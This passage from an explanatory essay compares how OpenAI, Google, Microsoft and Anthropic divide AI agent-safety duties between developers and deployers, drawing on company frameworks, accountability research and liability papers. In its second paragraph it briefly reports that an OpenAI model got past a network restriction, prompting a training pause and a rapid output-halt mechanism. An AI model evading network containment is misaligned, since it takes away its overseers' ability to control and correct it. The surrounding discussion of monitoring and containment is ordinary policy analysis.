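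OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is better evidence that the framework has some force. When the company couldn't rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, it paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites that finding and the Hugging Face incident as reasons to strengthen monitoring and containment at every stage of training. In August, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

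The later measures affect agents more directly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company trains its frontier models without live internet access and now monitors them in most internal and external settings. The white paper had left monitoring to deployers or users. OpenAI also held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The Chinese technology site IT之家 relays in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after one of them got past a network restriction in September. It adds that OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

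OpenAI spends time and money on these measures, so its self-imposed duties are more than promises. But it decides when it has met those duties and can rewrite them, and a small firm that builds on its models can't enforce them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also write and revise their own frameworks. A framework for severe risks does little to help an office manager whose AI assistant emails the wrong client.

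OpenAI's Model Spec is closer to her problem because it describes how models should treat ordinary requests. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that, under the October 2026 version, models should understand what people intend instead of following instructions literally. A model that did so reliably wouldn't buy a plane ticket when asked for cheesecake ingredients. But OpenAI concedes that its models don't yet fully reflect the document.

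### What critics of burden shifting have found

David Widder and Dawn Nafus studied a similar problem before OpenAI published its white paper. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2022, revised 2023), they interviewed 27 AI engineers about the questions in responsible AI guidelines. Many of the engineers didn't think it was their job, or within their power, to answer those questions. Some of the work went to low-status staff, and the engineers believed some of it was the job of the next or previous person in the chain.

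Widder and Nafus trace this to modularity, the practice of building software from parts that people can use without knowing how they work inside. Widder (2023), in *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability*, explains that modularity splits up the knowledge needed to judge a system. This makes it harder for engineers to know how others made a component or will use it, and to feel responsible for either. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* likewise concludes from the study that people may take responsibility only for the parts they directly control.

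The study supports part of the charge, because a developer that sees only its model may treat everything else as somebody else's job. But deployers may likewise assume that the developer has dealt with the model's faults. Widder and Nafus also suggest stating more clearly who is responsible for which ethical tasks. OpenAI's white paper and Google's risk map attempt something similar for safety, so the study is partly an argument for such documents.

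*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, where each participant can plausibly blame another part of the chain. It adds that a company may suffer for problems that began elsewhere, which gives deployers their own reason to want clearer duties for developers.

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) raises a concern about a different way to avoid liability. If liability depended mainly on blame, an agent's designers and operators could avoid it by failing to control the agent and pointing to its autonomy. The paper cites OpenAI's white paper as recognising this concern, because of the white paper's premise about human accountability. On this point at least, OpenAI didn't try to reduce anyone's responsibility.

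The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, proposes specific new work for developers. In *NIST RFI Response*, Mallah (2026) wants companies that sell access to models to register customers who run autonomous agents, flag signs of very large deployments and set criteria for suspending accounts. He also wants people with no commercial interest in a system to identify its risks. He says clear liability for developers, deployers and users would do the most to spread good security.

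Mallah thinks companies could do this with the monitoring they already have. Registration looks feasible, since a developer already knows who pays for access. Detecting dangerous use may be harder, because Anthropic has no reliable way to group a customer's API requests into one session. Still, the proposal shows that developers could take on duties beyond training without having to understand every deployer's business.

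### A verdict on each company

The charge that OpenAI gave developers the lighter share is largely right about its 2023 white paper, which gave developers the fewest duties and left out training, though the paper did not present this division as final. The charge is less accurate about OpenAI's later guidance, in which the company takes on training against prompt injection and, since the 2026 incidents, much more monitoring. It is right about OpenAI's contracts, which hold users responsible for what an agent does even when OpenAI trained the model and runs the product.

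Google's general risk map gives model creators and model consumers similar numbers of risks and controls, so developers don't get the lighter share overall. They do for accidental rogue actions, which Google assigns to deployers alone even though it traces them partly to the model. Google could correct this by adding creators to that entry and listing training among the controls.

Microsoft takes on most of the work for its finished Copilot products, so the charge that it gave itself the lighter share mostly fails there, except on prompt injection. The bigger fault is that Microsoft's scheme gives its supplier, OpenAI, no duty to fix a model's mistakes in Copilot, which reduces OpenAI's work rather than Microsoft's.

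Anthropic's guidance gives developers more agent safety duties than the other three companies' guidance does, so the charge that developers gave themselves the lighter share is weakest there. However, Anthropic opposes the detailed mandates that might define how much work is enough. The charge is stronger against Anthropic's consumer terms, which make individuals responsible for every action Claude takes for them.
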